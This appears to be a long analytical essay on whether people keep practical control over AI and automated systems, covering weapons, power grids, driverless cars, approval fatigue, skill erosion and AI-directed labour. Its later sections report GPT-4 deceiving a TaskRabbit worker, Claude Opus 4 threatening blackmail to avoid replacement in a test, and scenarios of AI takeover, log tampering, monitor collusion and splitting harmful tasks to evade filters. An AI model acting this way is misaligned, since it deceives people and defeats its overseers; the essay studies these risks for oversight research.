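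Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or large farm vehicles. Suppose a commander sends it into a valley for one hour at night, when farmers should be at home. The commander knows about the flaw and has planned around it, so the tracing condition holds. The weapon also does what the commander's reasons require as long as only tanks enter the valley. If a farmer drives in unexpectedly, the weapon no longer does what those reasons require, and nobody can call it back.

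The longer the weapon stays active, the more this matters. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a farm vehicle entering the valley is 0.5% in any hour, independent of other hours. The risk is then about 11% over a day and about 57% over a week. The limits are equally clear in each case, but the commander's knowledge of the valley goes out of date. Wood's argument is therefore strong for a short attack in a place the commander knows well, but much weaker for a weapon that waits for days.

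Wood accepts that a person who fires a gun blindly into the air doesn't control where the bullets land, but says they still control the gun. That is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but practical control concerns the outcome. A commander who releases a weapon without knowing what it will encounter likewise controls whether it is used, but not whether it hits anyone.

### When the company that makes the AI sets the limits

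Wood means limits set by the people who deploy a weapon. Anthropic and the Defense Department are in dispute over whether the company that supplies the AI can set limits too. The department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026. It wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and in fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic argued that AI models weren't reliable enough for such weapons, and the department replied that private companies shouldn't be able to constrain military action.

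Two courts have ruled in opposite ways on the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked it and called it "illegal and baseless", as The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one under a different law. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case requires a bad motive, and Lin found none. The appeals court held that the law it applied requires only a reasonable concern about risk. It accepted the department's fear that lives could be lost if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation.

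On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed three major pro-government rulings since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

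While the case is pending, Trump's June memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, as another law firm, Crowell & Moring (2026), noted. Seventeen former national security officials have warned the court that such penalties would discourage companies from building in safeguards.

Both sides have a reasonable claim about control. A supplier's limit takes options away from commanders who answer to an elected government, and a model that refuses during an operation could leave them without a good alternative. But commanders also lose practical control if they rely on a model that behaves in ways they didn't intend, and the supplier may know more about that risk than they do.

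The dispute has also shown how hard it can be to stop using an AI system. In March, Lin remarked that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it had real security concerns. According to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, the military was still using Claude at the time to support its bombing campaign in Iran, because it had built the model deeply into its systems. The Pentagon was free to stop, but doing so quickly would have disrupted the campaign.

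### What grid operators can override

Grid operators have relied on preset limits for much longer. Supply and demand on a grid must match at every moment. If a large power station fails, the frequency of the current drops, and if it drops too far, other stations disconnect to avoid damage. Automatic switches called relays prevent this by cutting off some customers at a set frequency. Engineers choose the frequency and the customers well in advance, and nobody approves the cut when it happens.

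On 9 August 2019, Britain lost several generators after a lightning strike. Little more than a minute later, the grid's frequency had fallen from 50 hertz to 48.8, and relays automatically cut off about 1.1 million customers. Operators didn't have time to choose which customers to disconnect. They did control the recovery, and all of those customers had power again within about 45 minutes.

This case supports Wood's account. The engineers knew what the relays would do, the relays did it, and the rest of the grid stayed up. The tracing condition is also met, because the relays followed a plan that particular people understood. But the relays also cut off Newcastle Airport, because they responded to the frequency and not to what each customer needed the power for. That is a failure under the tracking condition, and engineers can fix it in the way Wood recommends, by moving the airport to a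 circuit that the relays spare. The two accounts therefore work well together on the grid, since people can use the tracking condition to find missing limits and add them before the next emergency.

People can't decide in advance how to respond to an emergency they haven't foreseen. On 28 April 2025, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed within about half a minute of the first large loss of generation. The main problem was excessive voltage. Relays cut off customers as the frequency fell, but cutting off customers tends to push voltage up, so this defence was poorly suited to the fault. No operator could have worked that out and intervened in 30 seconds. People could have prevented the collapse only by acting earlier, for example by scheduling more power stations that could hold the voltage down.

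Operators have more time for other decisions, such as which power stations to run and which lines to take out of service. They have minutes or hours to overrule the software, but they can only do so if they know something is wrong. On 14 August 2003, alarm software failed at a utility in Ohio, and for more than an hour its operators didn't realise their grid was in trouble. They had the authority and the switches to disconnect customers, and a US-Canadian task force concluded that cutting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have stopped the failure from spreading. They didn't do so, and about 50 million people lost power.

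Grid operators are now starting to use AI tools in this slower part of the work. In 2025, California's grid operator announced a trial of Genie, software that uses generative AI to scan and summarise outage reports, which staff had previously searched by hand. Staff still decide what to do, and the software may well find things a tired person would miss. But if it leaves out an important report, staff could be in the same position as the operators in Ohio.

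### Remote helpers for driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, employs remote workers to help when a car's software can't determine what to do. For example, the software might request help identifying which lane is open at a building site. The worker answers after looking at the camera images. According to Waymo, the worker doesn't drive the car, and the software can reject the advice. A person can resolve the problem within seconds or minutes while the car waits.

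People can still order driverless cars off the road, but that power doesn't let them prevent a crash as it happens. In October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. At that speed, a remote worker would have had about two seconds to understand the scene and stop the car. California's regulators suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash, which took all of its driverless cars off the state's public roads.

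Remote help can also run short when many cars need it at once. A power cut on 20 December 2025 knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a person to confirm. So many requests arrived at once that answers came late, and stationary cars blocked junctions. Waymo then updated its software so that cars would proceed more decisively during power cuts and leave fewer decisions to people. This was probably the right fix for the traffic.

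### Who takes the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. She calls this person a moral crumple zone because they protect the reputation of the technology and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside during a crash. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its autopilot switched off when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots suddenly had to fly a plane whose instruments disagreed. Public accounts focused more on the pilots' mistakes than on the automation that had put them in that position.

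It is harder to say who was deciding when a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian crossing the road. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while its own system was driving, and relied on the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to step in. Vasquez was looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

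Vasquez had more control than Elish's term implies. US crash investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. But they also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive during long hours in which the car mostly drove itself. Only Vasquez got a criminal record, although Uber had designed both the car and the driver's job.

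Rules for weapons could have a similar effect. The Senate committee's bill calls for designs that let commanders "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". An officer with 20 seconds for each target can take responsibility without being able to change much. The bill would also require monitoring data and a way to stop the weapon, which would give the officer more practical control, but only if there were enough time to use them.

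## Do people still judge what they approve, and can they keep the skill?

People often accept wrong suggestions from AI systems, but how often depends heavily on how the suggestion reaches them. They may also lose the skill to spot wrong suggestions once AI does the work they used to practise on. Experiments and usage data support the first claim fairly well. The evidence for the second is a few short studies, plus mathematical models that make strong assumptions.

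### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues measured this bias in 27 radiologists who each read 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw a suggested rating of how suspicious each scan looked. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

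| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right. The very experienced radiologists were much better at resisting a wrong one, but even they got more than half of those scans wrong. The exact figures may not carry over to hospitals, because few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time. Radiologists might also trust a real product more than this one after it had read thousands of scans correctly.

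Pathologists in another experiment seemed to resist wrong AI advice much better. They estimated what share of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, first alone and then with AI advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that wrong advice overturned a correct first judgement about whether the share was above 25% in only 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. But the 560 include cases where the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so the rate among experts who faced wrong advice must have been higher. Good advice corrected a wrong first judgement in 29 cases, so the experts' changes of mind on this question were wrong slightly more often than right. Time pressure didn't make them give in more often, but it made their errors larger.

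Some people are also too reluctant to take an AI's advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public. Participants made an identification on their own, saw an AI recommendation, and could then change their answer. The cadets switched to a wrong recommendation less than half as often as the public did. In both groups, people ignored correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The experiment didn't measure how often people miss a problem because the machine hasn't flagged it, which was the error the Ohio grid operators made in 2003.

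The pathologists, the cadets and the public all committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while the radiologists saw the suggestion as they read the scan. The experiments differ in many other ways, but this difference in timing probably explains part of the gap. The vice-president in the data-centre case is in the radiologists' position, because the plan arrives first and working out an independent view would take weeks.

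The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of the AI's errors when a correction took extra work. Asking the AI to explain itself doesn't reliably solve this, because explanations sometimes make people trust wrong recommendations more, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

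Officials and doctors at work have done better than many of these participants. In 2020 De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of mistreatment to investigate. An algorithm shows them a risk score, and for a time a technical fault made some scores wrong. The workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Like Petrov in 1983, they had information besides the machine's output, since they could read the allegations and the family's records.

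In a medical trial, some specialists received a chatbot's assessment of their patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a classifier did barely better than chance at telling their clinical notes from those of doctors who had no chatbot. Diagnoses and treatment plans didn't differ significantly either. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence against rare errors, because a doctor who accepted one bad suggestion in a hundred would write almost the same notes as without the chatbot.

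### What people do when an agent asks permission

A coding agent can stop and ask before it runs a command that might delete files or send data elsewhere. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless.

To find out how well people check what they approve, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the approval requests. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

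Anthropic published these figures to explain why software, rather than people, should approve most actions, so it had an interest in a low number. The testers also had little reason to worry about files that weren't theirs. But the stakes were equally low throughout the session, so they can't explain the decline. Fatigue or habit is the most likely cause, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

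People approve plans less readily. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A rejection may only mean that they want a change, but it shows that they have compared the plan with what they wanted. With a single command, they often have nothing to compare. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The request looks routine, but whoever approves it permits everything in the script. Uninformative requests like this played a part in 31 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

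Users let AI agents act without approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching for trouble. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* stresses instead that experienced users grant much more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

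Users who turn off approval requests would interrupt more often even if they paid no more attention than before, because they can no longer stop the agent by refusing a request. Users supplied missing context or corrected the agent in only 32% of interruptions. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they supply context or correct the agent in about 3% of turns. That could be enough if the agent rarely goes wrong, but the number of interruptions doesn't measure how many errors people missed.

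People who carefully check the code an AI agent writes may not check its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% still often approved some kind of action without looking closely. Reviewing the code may not reveal that an agent deleted a database or leaked a password. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices were more likely to approve actions this way, so awareness of the danger evidently isn't enough to make people careful. These developers may also have used agents the most, and so heard about more incidents and faced more approval requests.

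### Do people check more when the stakes are higher?

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 249,834 conversations on the Claude website from April and May 2026. The Stanford University team chose the questions, and Claude sorted the conversations so that no researcher read them. A task counted as consequential if it affected outsiders, was hard to undo or could do a lot of damage inside an organisation. High-stakes tasks were irreversible or could have severe consequences. Of the conversations that involved a task, 44% were consequential and another 12% were high-stakes.

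Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) says that people delegated consequential tasks in over half of Claude conversations. That figure is too high, because 34% of the conversations involved no task that anyone could act on. The share of all conversations is about 37%, which is still substantial.

People did become more active as the stakes rose, though not on every measure at the highest stakes. They used Claude's output unchanged in 21% of the least important tasks and 13% of high-stakes ones. They substantially reworked it in 46% of the least important tasks, 60% of consequential ones and 52% of high-stakes ones. At the highest stakes, they also criticized the output less often, while requests for explanation rose from 11% to 21%.

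Shao and colleagues worry that this may weaken oversight where it matters most, but they also describe the requests for explanation as a form of scrutiny. Both could be true, because a person who asks what a clause in a contract means is checking it as well as they can, yet may still be unable to tell that the answer is wrong. Legal and financial guidance had the largest share of high-stakes conversations, at about 24%, and many people who ask for it presumably lack the expertise to rewrite it.

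The study also classed 72% of conversations as led by the person, with Claude assisting. But leading the conversation is only part of practical control, because a person can lead without knowing which options the AI left out.

Claude's sorting may contain errors that nobody can find. The researchers refined their instructions until Claude's answers matched their own, but they used only ten public conversations for each question. They also had no data from business accounts, where many of the most consequential approvals probably happen.

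### Does skill fade when AI does the work?

In the most widely cited case, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres. The centres had introduced AI software that highlights possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the software arrived. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a relative fall of about 21%.

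Lost skill is one explanation, but the researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random. The centres also did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed. Even with AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it three months earlier. A busier clinic or a different mix of patients would explain that lower rate more easily than lost skill would.

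Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. One group practised mathematics with an ordinary version of GPT-4, another with a tutor version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, and a third without AI. During practice, the ordinary version raised grades by 48% and the tutor version by 127%. In a later exam without AI, the students who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than the third group, while the tutor group scored about the same as the third group.

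These students were still learning the skill, not losing one they already had, so the result is more a warning about the next generation of reviewers than about today's experts. The harm depended on what the AI did for the students, not just on whether they used it.

Pilots have long worked with automation. Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that the automation usually handled, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which step came next and recognising a failed instrument.

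Manual skill can fade too. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 airline pilots to fly a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, were less precise than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. But the thinking tasks in the first study matter more for anyone who approves an AI system's plans, such as a vice-president who needs to know where a project stands and whether a reading makes sense.

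### A model of practice and forgetting

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, combine these findings in a mathematical model. Let H be a person's skill, from 0 to 1, and D the share of the work they delegate to AI. They learn at a rate a and forget at a rate b. Leaving out a small term for relearning from scratch, their skill changes over time as follows:

dH/dt = aH(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD

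The first term is learning. It is small if the person does little of the work, already knows nearly everything, or knows too little to build on. The second term is forgetting, which grows with delegation. Skill settles where the two are equal. Dividing both by H gives a(1 − H)(1 − D) = bD, and therefore:

H = 1 − (b/a) × D/(1 − D)

Suppose people learn ten times as fast as they forget, so b/a = 0.1. Someone who delegates half the work keeps a skill of 0.9. At 80% delegation, skill is 0.6, at 90% it is 0.1, and at about 91% it reaches zero. Skill falls faster at high delegation because it depends on D/(1 − D), the number of hours delegated for each hour of practice. This ratio is 1 at 50% delegation, 4 at 80% and 9 at 90%.

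Other models with the same basic idea give quite different curves. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) assumes that as skill falls, forgetting slows more than learning does. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) assumes that people learn and forget equally fast. The table shows where skill settles in each model, using the same ratio of 0.1 for the first two.

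| Share of work delegated | Park and colleagues | Huang and Vishnoi | Caosun and Aral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

At 90% delegation, the first two models give results that differ fivefold, though both start from reasonable assumptions. In the models, less practice means less skill, but we can't use them to determine how much delegation is safe until someone measures how skill changes with the amount of practice.

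So far, D has been fixed. In practice, people delegate more when the AI does better than they do. As they delegate, their skill falls and the AI's advantage grows, so they delegate even more. Huang and Vishnoi prove that, in their model, this feedback leads people either to do all the work with full skill or to delegate all of it and have no skill left, depending on where they start.

In their standard example, forgetting is twice as strong as learning. If the person and the AI both have a skill level of 0.5, the person recovers full skill if they start by delegating less than a third of the work, and loses it all if they start by delegating more. If both are at 0.9, the threshold is only about 5%. Better AI also prolongs the period in which delegation improves results, so a person can be on the way to losing the skill while their performance is still rising.

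### How solid is the threshold?

Park and colleagues estimate how capable an AI must be to set off such a collapse. They simulated groups of 100 people and varied the AI's capability, K, on the same scale from 0 to 1. Average skill stayed above 0.80 as long as K was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at a K of 0.85 and 0.16 at a K of 0.90. They put the threshold at about 0.85, and between 0.82 and 0.92 under other assumptions.

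No one has observed this threshold in real people, and the paper calls it a hypothesis that long-term studies have yet to test. In the equations alone, the outcome in which people keep their skill remains possible until K reaches 1. In the simulation, it disappears at a lower K because chance events push people into the spiral of delegation.

The data behind the forgetting rates are thin. For each of four fields, the researchers calculated the rate from a single reported decline. A 17% decline over the students' four sessions, for example, gives −ln(0.83)/4, or 0.047 per session. The model would have fitted any other decline just as perfectly, with a different rate. For the pilots, they treated a 38% failure rate as a 38% loss of skill. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet access as a proxy for delegation, but much else changed in those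 schools over the same two decades.

The values of K come from four tests, including a medical licensing exam, a bar exam and a set of short coding problems. The researchers divided each AI system's score by an expert's. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1, the newest system they included, averaged 0.96 in April 2025. Scores this close to the ceiling can hardly distinguish today's systems from one another. A high mark on a bar exam is also weak evidence of how well an AI system can plan a training run.

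Park and colleagues also claim that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. But in their own simulations, cutting people's ability to relearn from scratch to one twenty-fifth made recovery only 2.8 times as long, because each bit of regained skill speeds up further learning. Recovery may still be slow in practice if the AI remains available and people keep using it.

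The same simulations suggest that some practice helps, though perhaps not enough. With K at 0.9, doing 20% of tasks without AI raised average skill by 92%, from 0.16 to 0.31, which would still leave most people without most of their skill.

A more basic weakness is that the main versions of all three models count work done with AI as no practice. The Turkish students who used the tutor version learned about as much as those who practised alone. Shao and colleagues found that Claude taught the user something in 67% of the conversations they assessed for this, though they couldn't test what people remembered. A reviewer who argues with an AI system about its plan may well keep more skill than these models predict.

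### Why would an employer let skill erode?

Caosun and Aral show why even an employer who foresees the loss of skill may not stop it. In their simplest case, AI helps every worker equally. Output is S + αu − γu², where S is the worker's skill, u is the share of work done with AI, α is the AI's benefit, and γ reflects that people hand over the easiest tasks first.

Suppose a worker's skill and output are both 1 without AI, α and γ are also 1, skill adjusts at 30% a year, and the employer discounts the future at 10% a year. The employer then does best by using AI for 12.5% of the work. Output first rises to about 1.11. As skill falls toward 0.875, output drops below its original level of 1 after about seven years and settles at 0.98. The employer still benefits, because the early gains are worth more today than the later losses. The total discounted value is about 10.16, compared with 10 without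 AI.

Nobody has made a mistake in the case described so far. Caosun and Aral call it an augmentation trap when the worker ends up worse off than if the employer had never adopted AI. This can happen if managers care less about the distant future than workers do, or if the skill is valuable outside the job, for example when the worker looks for a new job. The ability to check a frontier training plan is also valuable to people outside the company, because the public would bear part of the damage from a bad plan. An employer that counts only its own losses would therefore invest too little in that ability.

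Shared knowledge has the same problem. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish general knowledge, such as how bonds work, from knowledge of one's own situation, such as how much risk one can afford. People usually acquire both through the same effort, and what they learn about bonds can help others. If an AI system tells them what to buy, they have less reason to make that effort. Each person's decision improves, but the community gains less general knowledge, which makes further learning less rewarding.

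In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, general knowledge eventually falls to zero if AI advice is accurate enough and people readily cut back their effort to learn. People can therefore be better off in the long run with moderately accurate advice than with very accurate advice. Better ways of sharing what people learn always help in the model. If AI systems produce new general knowledge themselves, some knowledge survives even if people stop learning, but people no longer contribute to it.

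At the company in the data-centre case, researchers used to learn about each run, and about training in general, by reading the experiment logs, and they passed this knowledge on to colleagues. If the planning system reads the logs instead, the next plan may be better, but fewer people at the company will be able to tell the vice-president what is wrong with it.

### When does a lost skill matter?

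People have given up many skills without regret. Few can navigate by the stars or work out a square root by hand, and most have used the time for something more useful. Park and colleagues accept that tools as limited as calculators do little harm. When they extend their model to two skills, a person who hands one to AI and spends all the freed time on the other gains slightly more skill overall. The advantage lasts only while AI is poor at the second skill. But even if AI becomes good at both, someone who gets better results without either skill may have lost nothing they care about.

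This reply works when people can recognise a bad result without the lost skill. A driver who can't read a map still notices when the satnav leads to a lake. But the reply fails if people need the lost skill to check the machine. A flaw in a training plan may not show until months after the run, when a model that passed its tests starts to behave badly. Even then, a head of research who no longer designs experiments may not recognise the flaw.

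The loss would also be hard for an employer to notice from ordinary results. The least and most experienced radiologists differed in accuracy by less than three percentage points when the suggestions were right, but by almost 26 when the suggestions were wrong.

Checking work might be a separate skill that people can keep without doing the work themselves. Editors can improve novels they couldn't have written, and a company could train reviewers to find flaws in plans rather than write them. Caosun and Aral doubt that the two skills are very separate. They argue that programmers learn to spot bad code largely by writing and debugging their own, and that even veterans begin to miss errors after months of relying on AI. Experiments so far haven't settled this, because they tested whether people could still do a task, not whether they could still judge someone else's attempt.

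Under the approval threshold worked out earlier, a person can sensibly approve some plans without checking them, but somebody still has to check a sample to find out how often such plans are good. The vice-president can manage without the skill of judging plans only while other people still have it and form their judgements independently of the planning system.

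## Could AI be in charge while it still needs human hands?

AI systems could direct events while people still do the physical work, if enough people follow instructions without knowing what the work is for. The need for human labour limits an AI system only when the people it needs would refuse and nobody else could replace them. In the data-centre case, the company can replace a manager who refuses, so the plan doesn't depend on the manager's agreement.

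Ajeya Cotra, writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, finds it plausible that AI systems could seize power everywhere and "maintain robust control while still depending on humans" for essential physical work. She adds that they could manipulate or coerce people into building the machinery that would make human labour unnecessary. Anyone who defends this claim has to explain how software without a body gets people to work for it.

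### How software gets people to work for it

The simplest way for an AI to get physical work done is to pay people to do it. As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out, an agent that hires a person gains that person's physical abilities, such as driving a car or attending a meeting. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post jobs for people to do. Nearly 600,000 people have signed up, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. The company says it has also worked on an AI-managed laundromat.

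*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 jobs publicly listed on 20 February. At least 99 were posted through channels meant for software, though a person could have been behind some of them. The site's data labelled the poster as human for 300 of the 303 jobs, including all 99 of those, so applicants had no reliable way to tell who was hiring them. Applicants saw a description of the task but not its purpose. The jobs still drew 50,953 applications, a median of 29 per job.

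Much less work seems to have been done. Only 37 jobs were marked "completed", and 35 of those showed no worker hired. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as a listing asked and sent proof, but was never paid. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman and didn't make a single cent* (2026) describes a similar experience. The early data show that many people will offer to work for a client they can't identify, but give little evidence that AI agents can organise those people to do anything complicated.

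People can also carry out a decisive physical act because someone has misled them. In 2017, two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, by smearing a nerve agent on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport. Both said they had thought it was a prank for a television show, and prosecutors eventually dropped the murder charges. No AI was involved, but an AI system could tell the same kind of story. In a safety test that OpenAI described in 2023, GPT-4 needed a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a visual puzzle for it. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

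*Agentic Misalignment*, which Anthropic published in 2025, also provides some evidence about coercion. In its tests, AI models at a fictional company read emails showing that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of runs of one version. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure is weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary use. But the models came up with the threat without anyone suggesting it.

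An agent that can't find one person willing to carry out a harmful plan might split it among several, so that one rents a van, another collects a parcel, and a third photographs a gate. Mehta and Deshkumar found that seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 of the 303 jobs, with one false alarm. Those jobs could be recognized from their descriptions, which included requests to create accounts in bulk. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that filters must also assess combinations of steps that look harmless separately. That is much harder if the agent spreads the steps across several websites, and the person renting the van has even less information to go on than the filter does.

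### Working with an AI in your ear

AI-directed labour is physical work that people do on detailed instructions from an AI system. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that it will be the first stage of rapid growth in physical production, before robot factories take over the work. Workers would wear phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. An AI system would watch them work, advise each person in real time and coordinate many people on one project. None of this requires better robots, so it could arrive soon after AI systems become good enough at planning.

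Forethought roughly estimates that having AI direct human workers could increase physical output about tenfold. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average one, and top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Office workers who move to manual jobs could double the manual workforce. Multiplying 1.75 by 3 by 2 gives 10.5. But these factors probably overlap, because good workers are one reason top firms do well. Some of those firms also have better machines, which advice can't replace. Even so, a threefold gain would give employers a strong reason to adopt AI direction, whether or not they wanted AI to be in charge.

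Warehouses already use software to manage people. In 2019, Colin Lecher reported in The Verge that Amazon's system tracked each worker's productivity and could generate warnings and dismissals without a supervisor's input, though Amazon said supervisors could override it. The company had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity at one Baltimore site in roughly a year. People had set the targets, so the system was closer to an automatic rule than an AI with its own plan. In 2021, California required large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas, and banned quotas that left no time for breaks or the toilet. A packer who ignored a quota risked dismissal, but legislators could change the rules for everyone.

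In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2023) imagines such systems spreading through the whole economy. They run warehouses, factories and data centres, write most code and make most financial trades, and people in these fields depend on other AI systems to explain what is going on. Christiano remarks that he wouldn't understand an Amazon warehouse today but trusts that somebody does, whereas in the world he imagines, often nobody would.

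People who can't follow an AI system's reasons have to judge it by its results. That rewards a system for making the results look good, for instance by altering the logs people would use to find an error. Other AI systems would do most of the monitoring, since people would be too slow. A technician told to replace a server couldn't tell whether the instruction was routine, and the only available explanation would come from another AI system.

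Christiano doesn't consider this world bad in itself. Even in his optimistic futures, AI systems could at some point take over if they all acted together, but they don't try. The danger is that many of them, including the monitors, could start to act against people at about the same time. Someone in his audience objected that a power grid failure could already kill a large share of humanity, and people have long depended on machines they don't understand. But a failed grid does nothing to stop engineers from repairing it, while AI systems trying to stay in control might mislead the engineers.

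### Would people refuse?

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss a society in which AI makes all the important decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do as they are told. Lee agrees that this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do, but he doubts that people would put up with it. He also thinks such a society would need tens of millions of workers, not the thousand Cotra suggests, because the work is so spread out. A mine in Chile, for example, needs somebody on site.

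His doubt is convincing for people who know they are keeping a hostile AI in power, but less so for people who are simply paid well to follow instructions through an earpiece. Delivery drivers already follow an app's instructions all day, and few of them see this as a political decision.

The political theorist Gene Sharp gave an older reason to think that workers have power. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), he argued that all rulers depend on the cooperation of the people they rule, who collect the taxes, run the trains and carry the guns. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow detained the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and prepared to storm the Russian parliament building. Officers of an elite KGB unit refused to take part, and the coup collapsed within three days. An AI system without robots would depend on people even more than the plotters did.

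How much refusal matters depends on how many people could do the task. Suppose 90% of people would refuse, and each decides independently. If an AI system can ask 100 people to do a task, the chance that they all refuse is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, so it will almost certainly find someone willing. If a plan instead has ten tasks and only one specialist can do each, the chance that all ten accept is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, so refusal will almost certainly stop the plan.

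The table varies the plan with ten tasks.

| Who can do each task | How people respond | Chance that all ten tasks get done |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 10% accept | 1 in 10 billion |
| 44 people | 10% accept | 91% |
| One specialist | 95% accept, because the task looks routine | 60% |
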